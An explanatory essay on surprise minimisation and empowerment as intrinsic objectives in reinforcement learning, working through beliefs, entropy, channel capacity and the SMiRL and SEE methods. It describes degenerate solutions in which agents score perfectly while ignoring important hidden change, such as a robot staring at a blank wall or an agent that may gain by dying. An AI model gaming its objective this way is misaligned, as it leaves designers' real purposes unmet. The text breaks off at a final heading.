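# Why agents that minimise surprise or maximise empowerment can ignore what matters in their environment

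## What an agent sees, what is there, and what it believes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. A designer usually writes the reward for a particular task, such as reaching a door. An intrinsic objective is instead a training signal that comes from the agent's own experience, with no reward from outside. Two well-known intrinsic objectives are surprise minimisation, which gives the agent a high score when what it encounters is predictable, and empowerment, which gives it a high score when its actions can have many distinguishable effects on what it will observe later.

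Minimising surprise and maximising empowerment both cause problems when the agent sees only part of its environment. For example, a robot with a camera might receive more reward the more predictable its next image is. If the robot drives up to a blank wall and stays there, it can predict every image, and no other behaviour will earn more. Objects behind it may move about or catch fire, but this doesn't affect the reward because the camera doesn't record it. To judge whether the robot has gone wrong, we need to distinguish between the state of the environment, the robot's observation of it and the robot's belief about it, and we need a way to measure how unpredictable each of them is.

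### Why train an agent without a task

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) traces the term "intrinsic motivation" to developmental psychology, where Ryan and Deci used it for doing something because the activity itself is satisfying. A machine needs a definition that doesn't refer to satisfaction. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial and research agenda, calls a reward intrinsic if its computation uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment. This restriction rules out an easy solution to the problem of the wall. A designer who knows where every object is could reward the robot for keeping the objects still, but that reward would depend on facts the robot has no access to.

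The practical case for such objectives is that task rewards can be too sparse to learn from. An agent in a maze with a single reward at the exit will collect nothing on almost every early attempt, so it has nothing to improve on. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, survey the field with a focus on sparse rewards and on learning abstract actions. They suggest that intrinsic objectives can help agents build skills that transfer between tasks. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, think that agents need such objectives most when they have a limited view of their environment. They also think that a generalist agent should learn to understand its environment before anyone gives it a specific goal, and that it may then reach sparse goals faster.

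None of this settles which intrinsic objective to use. Surprise minimisation rewards agents for avoiding surprise, but many methods in the literature reward them for seeking it, on the grounds that agents learn from surprising experiences.

### State, observation and belief

Rhinehart and colleagues use a controlled hidden Markov process, which is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the usual model of decision-making under partial observation, without the reward function. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and two tables of probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and O(o | s) is the probability that the agent's sensors deliver observation o in state s. At each step the agent receives an observation and acts, and the next state is then drawn from P. The agent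 never receives the state itself.

"State" here means everything in the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver at one step, such as one camera image. The environment is partially observed when an observation does not reveal the whole state. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024) gives the example of a trader who can see current prices and volumes but not most of the market's general sentiment, which also helps determine what the market does next.

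A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that reacts only to the latest observation has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot lost in an office building. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but allow some chance that it is on the fifth. If it kept only its best guess, it would lose track of its doubt, which is a good reason to go and read a sign. The agent in the paper therefore keeps a belief, which here means only a probability distribution over the states, given its observations and actions so far.

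After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ C

The sum over s gives the predicted probability that the environment is now in state s′. Multiplying by O(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states that make the agent's latest observation more likely, and the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1.

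Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four cells in a row. The third is a goal that the agent can recognise, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise carries the agent west, but a move into the wall at either end leaves it in place. The agent begins with a belief of one third in each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Based on the move alone, the probabilities are 0.067 for cell 1, 0.3 for cell 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for cell 4. Because the agent does not see the goal, it sets the third figure to zero and divides the others by their sum, which gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent's belief has changed a good deal between the two moves, although it observed the same thing after each.

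Such a belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, further details of its history add no information about the present state. This holds only if P and O are correct. A robot with only a camera has to learn them, often by training a latent state-space model, which infers a compact hidden state from observations and predicts how that state changes. The accuracy of the robot's belief then depends on the accuracy of the model.

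### Four quantities in bits

In information theory, the surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to it. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An outcome assigned a probability of 1/4 has −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits of surprise, and an outcome assigned a probability of 1 has none.

Entropy is the average of surprise, H = −Σ p log₂ p. For four equally likely outcomes it is 4 × (1/4) × 2 = 2 bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon calculates an entropy of 1.75 bits for four letters with less even probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. He also shows that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain and, for a given number of outcomes, highest when all are equally likely.

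Surprise depends on the model as well as on the world, and average surprise equals entropy only when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If four outcomes occur equally often, their entropy is 2 bits, but a model that puts 1/2 on one of them and 1/6 on each of the others incurs about 2.19 bits of surprise on average. Entropy also depends on which distribution is used. If a lamp alternates between red and green, the next colour has an entropy of zero given the last one. Over a whole episode (one run of the agent from start to finish), the lamp spends equal time on each colour, and the entropy of that distribution is 1 bit. This second quantity, the entropy of the share of an episode that the environment spends in each state, is called visitation entropy. It is low when the environment is held still and can be high when the environment changes in a perfectly predictable way.

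Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Shannon's example is a line that carries zeros and ones equally often and gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. Each symbol sent has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.081 bits remain on average once the received symbol is known, so the line conveys 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per symbol. This is less than 0.99 because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line were pure noise, half the symbols would still be right by chance, but the mutual information would be zero.

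Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between inputs and outputs that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. If four buttons control three lamps, and two of the buttons light the same lamp, pressing all four equally often lights the lamps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which conveys 1.5 bits. Pressing the two redundant buttons less often can make the lamps equally likely, which conveys log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the channel's capacity. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states or observations. Belikov computes an empowerment of 2 bits for an agent in the central cell of a small grid, where each of four moves leads to a different neighbouring cell.

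These tools can show how far an objective based on observations may diverge from the true state. Zamboni and colleagues study agents that maximise the entropy of their observations to encourage exploration. They point out that if every state produced the same observation, every policy would be optimal for such an agent, regardless of which states it visited. They call this case rather unrealistic, but add that observations in practical problems can be very unreliable. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example. A rescue robot searching unknown terrain for a wounded person can raise the entropy of its observations by turning its camera in every direction, without covering the terrain.

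The main guarantee in the first of these papers that uses entropy alone is that H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S), where S is the state and X is the observation. If the sensor adds little noise, varied observations imply varied states, which is useful for an agent that explores. The inequality doesn't help with an agent that *minimises* the entropy of its observations, because it gives a lower bound on the entropy of the state and the agent's designer would need an upper bound. Shannon's identities give the exact relation H(S) = H(X) − H(X | S) + H(S | X), where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation. When the agent faces the blank wall, the first two terms are zero, but the third can be as large as the number of hidden possibilities allows.

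### What makes a solution degenerate

Rhinehart and colleagues write of "degenerate solutions that ignore important factors of variation". A factor of variation is a part of the environment that can change, such as a moving object. A degenerate solution is behaviour that scores at or near the optimum of an objective but defeats the purpose of choosing that objective. A badly trained agent would score badly, but the robot at the wall has a perfect score, and more training would only bring it to the wall sooner. Belikov lists similar cases, including an agent that seeks out prediction errors and gets stuck in front of a source of noise, and an empowered agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings.

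Whether a solution meets the first half of the definition can be calculated. Whether it meets the second half depends on what the objective was for, because that purpose determines what counts as "important" in the phrase above. Standing at the wall is harmless if the thing moving about behind the robot is dust in a sunbeam, but it is neglect if the thing is a loose trolley in a hospital ward, even though the observations and the score can be identical in both cases. Rhinehart and colleagues want an agent that gains control over its environment, and hiding fails by that standard. Someone who wanted the agent only to find a place where it could reliably remain undisturbed might be content with it. Calling a solution degenerate therefore requires a view on which factors of variation matter, and that view cannot come from the objective itself.

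### Two rooms and one particle

To allow exact calculation, we simplify TwoRoom, an environment that Rhinehart and colleagues built for their experiments with camera images. The simplified version has a dark room and a busy room with one particle in it. At each step, the particle jumps to one of four cells with equal probability, including the cell it is already in. Once the agent stops the particle, it stays where it is permanently. We assume that the particle's motion matters.

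In the dark room the agent sees a blank. In the busy room it sees which cell the particle is in and whether the particle is loose or at rest. It has three actions: stay, change room, and stop. The stop action works only in the busy room, and it fixes the particle in the cell where the agent has just seen it. The agent knows all these rules, so it updates its belief exactly by Bayes' rule and doesn't rely on a learned model that might be inaccurate.

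The state consists of the agent's room, the particle's cell and whether the particle is loose, which makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 states. There are only nine observations, because the agent sees the same blank in all eight states where it is in the dark room. Its beliefs can still differ between some of these states. If the agent leaves the particle loose and walks into the dark room, after one step it assigns a probability of 1/4 to each cell, whatever it saw before it left. If it stops the particle first, it sees the same blank but remains certain which cell the particle is in.

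The agent may start in either room. We compare three policies by how well each does in the long run, after its opening moves.

| Policy | What the agent does | What it then sees | The particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Goes to the dark room and stays there | A blank at every step | Keeps jumping |
| Watch | Goes to the busy room and stays there | The loose particle, in a fresh random cell at each step | Keeps jumping |
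| Intervene | Goes to the busy room, stops the particle, then stays there | The particle at rest in one cell | Stays put |

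## The case for minimising surprise

Living things survive only within a narrow range of conditions and work hard to stay there. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people, who build cities and supply their homes with water, food and gas to protect themselves from heat, cold and storms. New situations keep arising whether or not anyone looks for them, so on this view the challenge is keeping conditions steady. To do that, an organism may have to build a home, escape predators and find food. It may even have to be curious, since foraging in unlikely places can turn up a better way to satisfy its hunger. Berseth and colleagues therefore ask whether an artificial agent whose only aim is to preserve order would also learn useful behaviour.

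### The free-energy principle

The idea that agents minimise surprise comes from neuroscience. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, start from the premise that an animal has to stay within a limited set of states to remain the kind of animal it is, as a fish has to stay in water. If someone recorded the animal's state many times, the distribution of those states would have low entropy. Entropy is average surprise, so the animal must, on average, avoid states that are surprising for an animal of its kind.

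An animal can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to sum over every possible cause of what it senses. Friston and colleagues propose that it instead minimises free energy, which is never smaller than surprise and which the animal can compute from its sensations and its model of the world. It can lower its free energy through perception, by improving its estimate of what is causing its sensations, or through action, by making its sensations match its model's predictions. *Answering Schrödinger's question* applies this free-energy principle to all biological systems.

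The argument moves from the animal's states to its sensations, a step that matters for agents that see only part of their environment. Friston and colleagues write that minimising the entropy of sensory signals is "necessary but not sufficient" for minimising the entropy of the hidden states behind them. The animal's senses must also carry as much information as possible about those states, and Friston and colleagues assume that natural selection has ensured this. No comparable process has ensured it for a robot that can turn its only camera to a blank wall.

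### How SMiRL works

SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. The first version of *SMiRL* (2019) appeared in December of that year, and Berseth and colleagues gave a talk on the finished paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Their method doesn't require a model of what is normal for an animal or a robot. The agent builds a new model in every episode from the states it has met so far:

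1. The episode begins with a memory that holds only the initial state.
2. The agent fits a density model to its memory. This model, p_θ(s), assigns a probability to every possible state s, and θ stands for the model's parameters.
3. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
4. The agent receives the reward log p_θ(s) for the new state, which is minus its surprise. It then adds the state to its memory and fits the model again.
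5. At the end of the episode the agent discards its memory. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the rewards to improve the policy, which carries over to the next episode.

The density models can be simple. In the video game Tetris, the model records how often each square of the board has been full, and multiplies the probabilities for the squares to get the probability of the whole board. For a robot, the model fits a normal distribution to each joint angle and velocity. The reward then falls with the squared distance of each measurement from its average so far, divided by its variance. Camera images are harder to model in this way, so Berseth and colleagues also train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. They train this network across episodes, because one episode doesn't contain enough data, and fit a new density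 model to the compressed images in each episode.

These models ignore the order in which states occur. For the lamp that alternates between red and green, SMiRL's model assigns each colour a probability of about one half, so the surprise is about 1 bit at every step. SMiRL therefore rewards an agent for keeping things the same, and even perfectly predictable change lowers the reward.

Berseth and colleagues justify the reward with a bound on the entropy of the states that the agent visits:

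Σₜ H(sₜ) ≤ −Σₜ E[log p_θₜ₋₁(sₜ)]

The left-hand side is the sum of the state's entropies at each step. The right-hand side is the expected total surprise, measured at each step with the model from the step before. Errors in the model's probabilities can only increase average surprise, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on the left, and an agent that lowers the right-hand side lowers that bound.

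Strictly, the inequality requires a model that doesn't depend on the episode, and SMiRL's model does. Suppose the agent in the busy room stops the particle at the start of every episode. The particle comes to rest in a random cell, so across episodes its position has an entropy of 2 bits at every later step. Within each episode, however, the model soon assigns a high probability to the particle's actual cell, and the surprise falls towards zero. The reward therefore limits the entropy of the next state given the episode so far. This is arguably the better quantity to limit, because the agent can then settle into a different steady condition in each episode.

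### Accepting surprise now to avoid it later

*Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) explains that an agent can raise its reward either by visiting states that are already familiar or by visiting states that will change its model so that later states become familiar. An example of the second is an agent that builds a house in changing weather. Building produces unfamiliar states, but life in the finished house is more predictable than life outside.

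For example, suppose the weather takes one of four forms at random at each step, and the agent can walk into a shelter where it always sees the same thing. Its model gives each of these five states a probability proportional to one plus the number of times the state has occurred. After eight steps outdoors, with each kind of weather occurring twice, the model assigns 3/13 to each kind of weather and 1/13 to the shelter. One more step outdoors would produce log₂(13/3) ≈ 2.1 bits of surprise and a step into the shelter would produce log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would stay outside.

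But the shelter becomes more familiar with each step the agent spends inside. Surprise there falls to 2.8 bits, then 2.3, then 2.0, and keeps falling, while outdoors it stays at about 2.1. After eight steps, both totals are about 17 bits. After twenty, the agent in the shelter has accumulated about 28 bits, and an agent that stayed outside would have accumulated about 42.

The best action in this example depends on more than the agent's current state. If the episode has only five steps left, the agent should stay outside, because it won't have time to make up for the surprise of entering. If it had spent its first eight steps in the shelter, leaving would be surprising. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy the model's parameters θ and the time step t as well as the state. The parameters show which states are familiar. The time step shows how much of the episode remains and how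 much one new state will change the model, since a tenth state shifts an average more than a hundredth does. Without θ and t, the same action in the same state would earn different rewards depending on information the policy didn't have.

### What SMiRL agents learned to do

Berseth and colleagues tested their method in video games and on a simulated humanoid robot. They compared it with two methods that reward novelty. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards an agent for reaching states that its model of the environment failed to predict. Random network distillation (RND) rewards it for reaching states where one neural network can't yet predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. They also compared it with an oracle, an agent trained on the true task reward.

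In Tetris, pieces of three squares fall onto a board four squares wide and ten high, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. The board fills up unless the player completes rows, which then disappear. Berseth reports that after 2,000 epochs of training SMiRL played almost perfectly, without dying, and matched the oracle. ICM created more and more distinct patterns of blocks, and its scores got worse. SMiRL succeeds because of its density model. If the upper rows are usually empty, the model assigns a low probability to a pile of blocks that reaches them, so the agent gains by clearing rows.

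Two other tasks use VizDoom, a version of the first-person shooter Doom for AI research. In TakeCover, enemies throw fireballs and the agent can only move left or right. In DefendTheLine, enemies also approach the agent, which has a gun and limited ammunition. The agent receives camera images. It learned to dodge the fireballs in TakeCover, where an explosion fills the view with an unusual image.

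The humanoid tasks put the robot in danger of falling. It starts at the edge of a cliff with a forward speed of 1 metre per second, on a treadmill that carries it backwards at the same speed, or on a thin pedestal while boxes hit it. With SMiRL, the robot learned to brace itself against the ground at the cliff, jump forward on the treadmill and keep its balance on the pedestal. With ICM, it jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, because falls produce a wide variety of new states. Berseth got even better results on the treadmill by adding ICM's reward to SMiRL's. The two are compatible because ICM rewards transitions that the agent can't yet predict, while SMiRL rewards states that it has often been in.

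Minimising surprise doesn't favour survival in every game. In a game like Tetris, the agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so each further step can only lower its total reward. If dying ends the episode, the agent may therefore gain by dying. Berseth and colleagues count how many times the agent dies within a single episode of Tetris, which suggests that dying didn't end the episode and so couldn't spare the agent further negative rewards.

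Surprise minimisation can also supplement a task reward. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, trained a simulated controller to set energy prices for office workers so that they would shift their consumption to cheaper hours. With a SMiRL term weighted at about 0.12, the controller reached the same task reward as without it, but converged in about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. At weights of 0.25 and above, it did worse than with no SMiRL term, possibly because it explored too little. Even the successful version moved consumption into a large peak just before the expensive hours, which would be bad for a real grid. Arnold and colleagues attribute the peak to a cost missing from their simulation, and neither part of the reward gave the controller a reason to avoid the peak.

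### Unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that change even if the agent does nothing. They say that without such disruption, an agent could keep conditions steady through inaction. They defend this choice by saying that most real environments are disruptive, whereas the usual benchmarks are unrealistically static. The first condition on their case is therefore that the environment must be unstable.

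One way to tell unstable environments from stable ones is to compare agents. If a trained agent ends up with much less entropy than another agent in the same environment, there was disorder for it to remove. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit formula for a comparison of this kind:

f = |H(agent) − H(random)| ÷ H(random)

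H(agent) is the entropy of the states that a trained agent visits in an episode, and H(random) is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. If a random agent's entropy is 10 bits and a surprise minimiser's is 4, f is 0.6, because the surprise minimiser's entropy is 60% lower. In a stable environment, the random agent's entropy is already low, so the surprise minimiser can't get its own much lower.

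Hugessen and colleagues, including Berseth, tested surprise minimisation in both kinds of environment with five seeds (independent training runs). In Tetris, it was a better training signal than the task reward, but that reward was zero except for a penalty for losing, so it gave the other agent little to learn from. On a large map with randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-minimising agent learned to catch them, since caught butterflies no longer move about. In a motionless maze, it stood still and ignored the exit. It also scored zero in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, when given images as input. The agent can't stop the constantly moving traffic, so instability probably helps only where the agent can reduce it.

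Later researchers treat this condition as a serious limit on the method. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) objects that surprise minimisation needs strong assumptions about how random the environment is. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) notes that in a static maze, any policy of staying put minimises surprise. These objections don't refute the original claim for unstable environments, but a designer has to know in advance which kind of environment the agent will face.

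### When the agent can't see the whole state

The second condition is that the agent observes the full state. Berseth and colleagues assume this in their formal problem and say that others could extend the method to partial observation. Fickinger and colleagues extend the reward by simply replacing the state with the observation, which gives log p_θ(o). But the bound then applies to the entropy of observations, and the hidden part of the environment can vary as much as before.

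One of the original tasks, HauntedHouse, breaks this condition. The agent sees only the part of the map around it, and enemies pursue it from the start. It can reach a safe room, which the enemies can't enter, by going down hallways and through randomly placed doors. The journey is more surprising than staying where it is, so the task tests whether the agent will accept surprise now for predictability later. Berseth and colleagues report that their agents learned to escape the enemies without any task reward, but also note that SMiRL's objective doesn't inherently encourage exploration.

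Reaching the safe room counts as success because the task is to escape. The enemies can keep moving through the rest of the house, but once they are out of sight, their movements no longer affect the agent's reward. HauntedHouse therefore shows that an agent with a partial view can learn to protect itself by minimising surprise. It is not evidence that such an agent would control the unseen part of its environment, because the agent succeeded by leaving that part behind.

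## The case for maximising empowerment

Surprise minimisation does not reward an agent for things it could do but never does. Empowerment measures that unused ability. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), sum up the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a measure of how good a situation is that would apply to any creature. Bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar steady, but each group of species had to evolve its own set of quantities to regulate. The researchers noticed that doing well by more specific measures of success tends to give a creature more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach other places and reproduce, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. In the board game Othello, players do better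 if they keep more moves available.

Such a measure might also help where evolution is too slow. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that one wrong action can kill an animal, and that it can try only a small fraction of possible behaviours in its lifetime. If it could tell from its present situation how many options it had, it would have some guidance before a more specific drive evolved.

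An agent's empowerment depends only on the differences its actions can make to its own sensors. Counting the available actions isn't enough, because several may have the same result, and whether two results are the same depends on who is observing them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of this, it doesn't count towards the patient's empowerment.

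### Counting options in bits

Empowerment looks a fixed number of steps, n, into the future. Suppose an agent in state s commits to a sequence of n actions and then takes one observation. Its n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the sequence to that observation:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. The mutual information equals H(Oₙ | s) − H(Oₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ, s). The first term is high if the agent could bring about many different observations, and the second is low if each sequence has a predictable result. If a camera showed a blank whatever the agent did, both terms would be zero, and so would the mutual information. It would also be zero if the camera showed pure noise, because both terms would be high but would cancel. Predictability therefore doesn't give an agent empowerment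 unless it can also choose between different outcomes.

In an environment without randomness, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues calculate it for an agent on an unbounded grid that senses its own position and can move in four directions or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. If it starts in a corner, where walls block two directions, it can be in any of (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cells.

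| Steps | Cells reachable in the open | Empowerment | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |

The agent reaches these figures only if it uses redundant sequences less often, as with the redundant buttons that light the same lamp. Five of the 25 two-step sequences end where the agent started, so choosing all 25 equally often would convey only 3.54 bits instead of 3.70.

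Unlike surprise minimisation, empowerment can distinguish between places even when nothing else in the environment moves. In a 100-cell maze tested by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent could reach 46 cells within five steps from the best position and 11 from the worst. They also placed a pushable box on an open grid. Near the box, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. Empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits when the agent couldn't sense the box.

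### Why useful behaviour might follow

An agent can use empowerment to choose its actions, taking whichever one leads to the state with the highest empowerment. Defenders of this approach expect such an agent to stay alive, gather resources and reshape its surroundings.

The simplest argument for maximising empowerment is that it favours survival. Once an agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) found a similar effect in a standard control problem, where an agent pushes a cart left or right with a pole hinged to the top. They computed empowerment over ten pushes, using the pole's final angle as the observation. If the pole leaned too far, it fell whatever the agent did, and empowerment dropped to zero. An agent that maximised empowerment kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given it that task.

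In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) tried the same approach on harder problems. One was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. By looking three actions ahead, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth until it was upright and then held it there, much as a purpose-built controller would have. The agent also kept a bicycle from falling over from a wide range of starting positions. It brought a two-part robot, built like a gymnast on a high bar, into a handstand, although for this task they had given it a ready-made balancing action that worked only near the handstand.

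These tasks suit empowerment well, because the position a designer would choose as the goal also gives the agent many options. In a continuous system without noise, almost any two action sequences lead to slightly different results, so every state has close to the highest possible empowerment. Jung and colleagues therefore added noise to make similar results harder to tell apart. Although the definition of empowerment stayed the same, they had to choose the noise level and how far ahead the agent looked separately for each task, by trial and error.

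Resources matter because they give actions effects they wouldn't otherwise have. An agent with wood can choose whether there will be a table, while an agent without wood gets the same result from trying to build one as from doing nothing. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes a simple case in a simulated world of blocks. The agent could carry one block at a time, and at each turn it chose the action that led to the highest 15-step empowerment. When a stream of lava cut it off from most of the world, it usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and walked across. Holding the block increased the number of places it could reach, and putting it down over the lava increased that number again, so the agent made a bridge without specifically looking for a way across.

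In another experiment, the agent's body determined what it built. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to make staircases. One that could fly cleared blocks out of its way. A third, which could neither climb nor fly, usually stayed where it was because it couldn't have got out of a hole. But its empowerment included the places it could have reached by digging, even though it never dug. A variant called sustainable empowerment avoids this by counting only states from which the agent could return.

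All of these agents had an exact model of their world and knew its complete state, and their empowerment depended only on where they could end up. The experiments support the claim that maximising empowerment can lead agents to change their environment, but they don't show whether this would still happen if an agent had to learn about its environment from a partial view.

### What the agent knows, and when it can react

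The basic definition leaves open how much the agent knows when it chooses an action. Suppose one button lights a lamp red and another lights it green, but which button gives which colour is random. The agent later sees only the colour. If it doesn't know the wiring, each button is equally likely to give red or green, so its empowerment is zero. If it knows the wiring, it can choose the colour, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

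Klyubin and colleagues (2008) use "context" to mean what an agent knows about its situation. Context-free empowerment ignores this knowledge, while contextual empowerment is the average of the values calculated for each context. Knowledge can never lower an agent's empowerment, because the agent could always ignore what it knows. In their example, a robot dog tilted its head and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, where they sometimes placed a book. Knowing whether the book was there raised the robot's empowerment, because the book changed how tilting affected the distance reading. An empowerment-maximising agent therefore has a reason to keep track of hidden facts that affect the results of its actions.

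Empowerment also depends on when the agent gains that knowledge. In open-loop empowerment, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In closed-loop empowerment, it chooses among policies that can react to what it sees along the way. Suppose the wiring of the buttons becomes visible only after the agent's first step. No sequence fixed in advance can use this information, so open-loop empowerment is still zero. Closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can choose the policy "make the lamp red" or "make the lamp green" and check the wiring before pressing a button. The closed-loop version is closer to what trained agents do, since they normally react to their observations. The experiments with poles, pendulums and blocks all used the open-loop version, which is much easier to compute.

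*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes potential from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the most information an agent could convey from a given state with any set of behaviours, so it measures how good the state is. Effective empowerment is the information that one particular set of behaviours conveys. In the open cell on the grid, an agent whose only skills are "go north" and "go east" has an effective one-step empowerment of 1 bit, while the cell's potential empowerment is 2.32 bits. The agent can raise its effective empowerment towards the potential figure by learning better skills where it is, but to raise the potential figure it has to move or change its surroundings.

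### Estimating empowerment

For small problems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity. It starts with all action sequences equally likely, then repeatedly gives more probability to those whose results differ most from the average result. This requires the probability of every result of every sequence. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three steps but almost 10 million of ten steps, and the computation for each adjustment in the version that Jung and colleagues used grows with the square of that number. The agents in the block world had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, giving about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. The agents tried 1,000 of these at random and counted the different places where they ended.

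An agent also needs a model of what its actions do. Jung and colleagues trained one from the agent's own experience of the pendulum, and gave the agent a bonus for actions whose results the model couldn't yet predict well. Without this bonus, an agent might avoid a place because it hadn't learned how much it could do there.

Neural networks offer a way round the long list of sequences. In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende published a method that Ji and colleagues call VIM. It trains a decoder, q, to guess which action sequence the agent used, given the states before and after. The better the decoder can do this, the more distinguishable the results must be. For any decoder,

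I(A; S′ | s) ≥ E[log₂ q(A | s, S′) − log₂ p(A | s)]

where A is the sequence, S′ is the state that follows and E is the average over what actually happens. This is called a variational lower bound. If two actions always lead to different states and the agent picks each half the time, the true information is 1 bit. A decoder that gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 yields log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits, and one that can only guess yields zero. Training the decoder brings the bound closer to the true value.

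VIM must also find the best distribution over sequences, which, for a given decoder, gives more probability to sequences that the decoder can identify from their results. Calculating this distribution exactly would require summing a weight over every possible sequence, so VIM trains a second network to approximate the logarithm of that sum and uses this approximation as its estimate of empowerment.

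Zhao and colleagues took a different approach in 2021 with LatentGCE. According to Ji and colleagues, it learns to compress states and action sequences into lists of numbers, related by a linear rule with Gaussian noise. This relation is a channel whose capacity has a known formula when the input's power is limited. In one dimension the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power), so a signal 15 times as powerful as the noise can carry 2 bits. LatentGCE therefore needs no decoder to guess the actions. But it needs experience of many action sequences in the states where empowerment is high, which is harder to collect in larger environments. Both VIM and LatentGCE estimate open-loop empowerment, and neither had worked reliably in large environments.

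### How SEE works

Ji and colleagues call their own method SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It estimates closed-loop empowerment by counting, in effect, how many different skills an agent can carry out from a state. A skill is a policy that takes a list of random numbers, z, as an extra input, so that different values of z can lead to different behaviour. SEE trains two policies together. The potential policy looks for states with many options, and the skill policy then uses those options. In their largest experiment, training worked as follows:

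1. The potential policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode.
2. SEE then draws a random z, and the skill policy controls the agent for up to 900 more steps with that z.
3. A classifier learns to identify z from the state in which a skill began and a later state, which is on average 20 steps further on.
4. The skill policy receives a reward of log q(z | s₀, s′) − log p(z), where s₀ is the state in which the skill began, s′ is the state just reached, and q is the classifier's probability. It earns more when the result of the skill reveals which skill it was.
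5. For any state, SEE averages the rewards it predicts for eight randomly drawn skills that begin there. This average is its estimate of the state's empowerment, and it becomes the reward for the potential policy.

The reward in step 4 has the same form as the variational bound, with skills in place of action sequences. Its discounted average can't exceed the effective empowerment of the skills, which can't exceed the potential empowerment of the state. Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between training the classifier and improving the skills raises effective empowerment from a fixed starting state if the classifier is perfect at every round. They acknowledge that this condition doesn't hold in practice. SEE also uses a neural network to predict the skills' rewards, and that network can overestimate them, so the estimate may exceed the true value.

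### What SEE agents did

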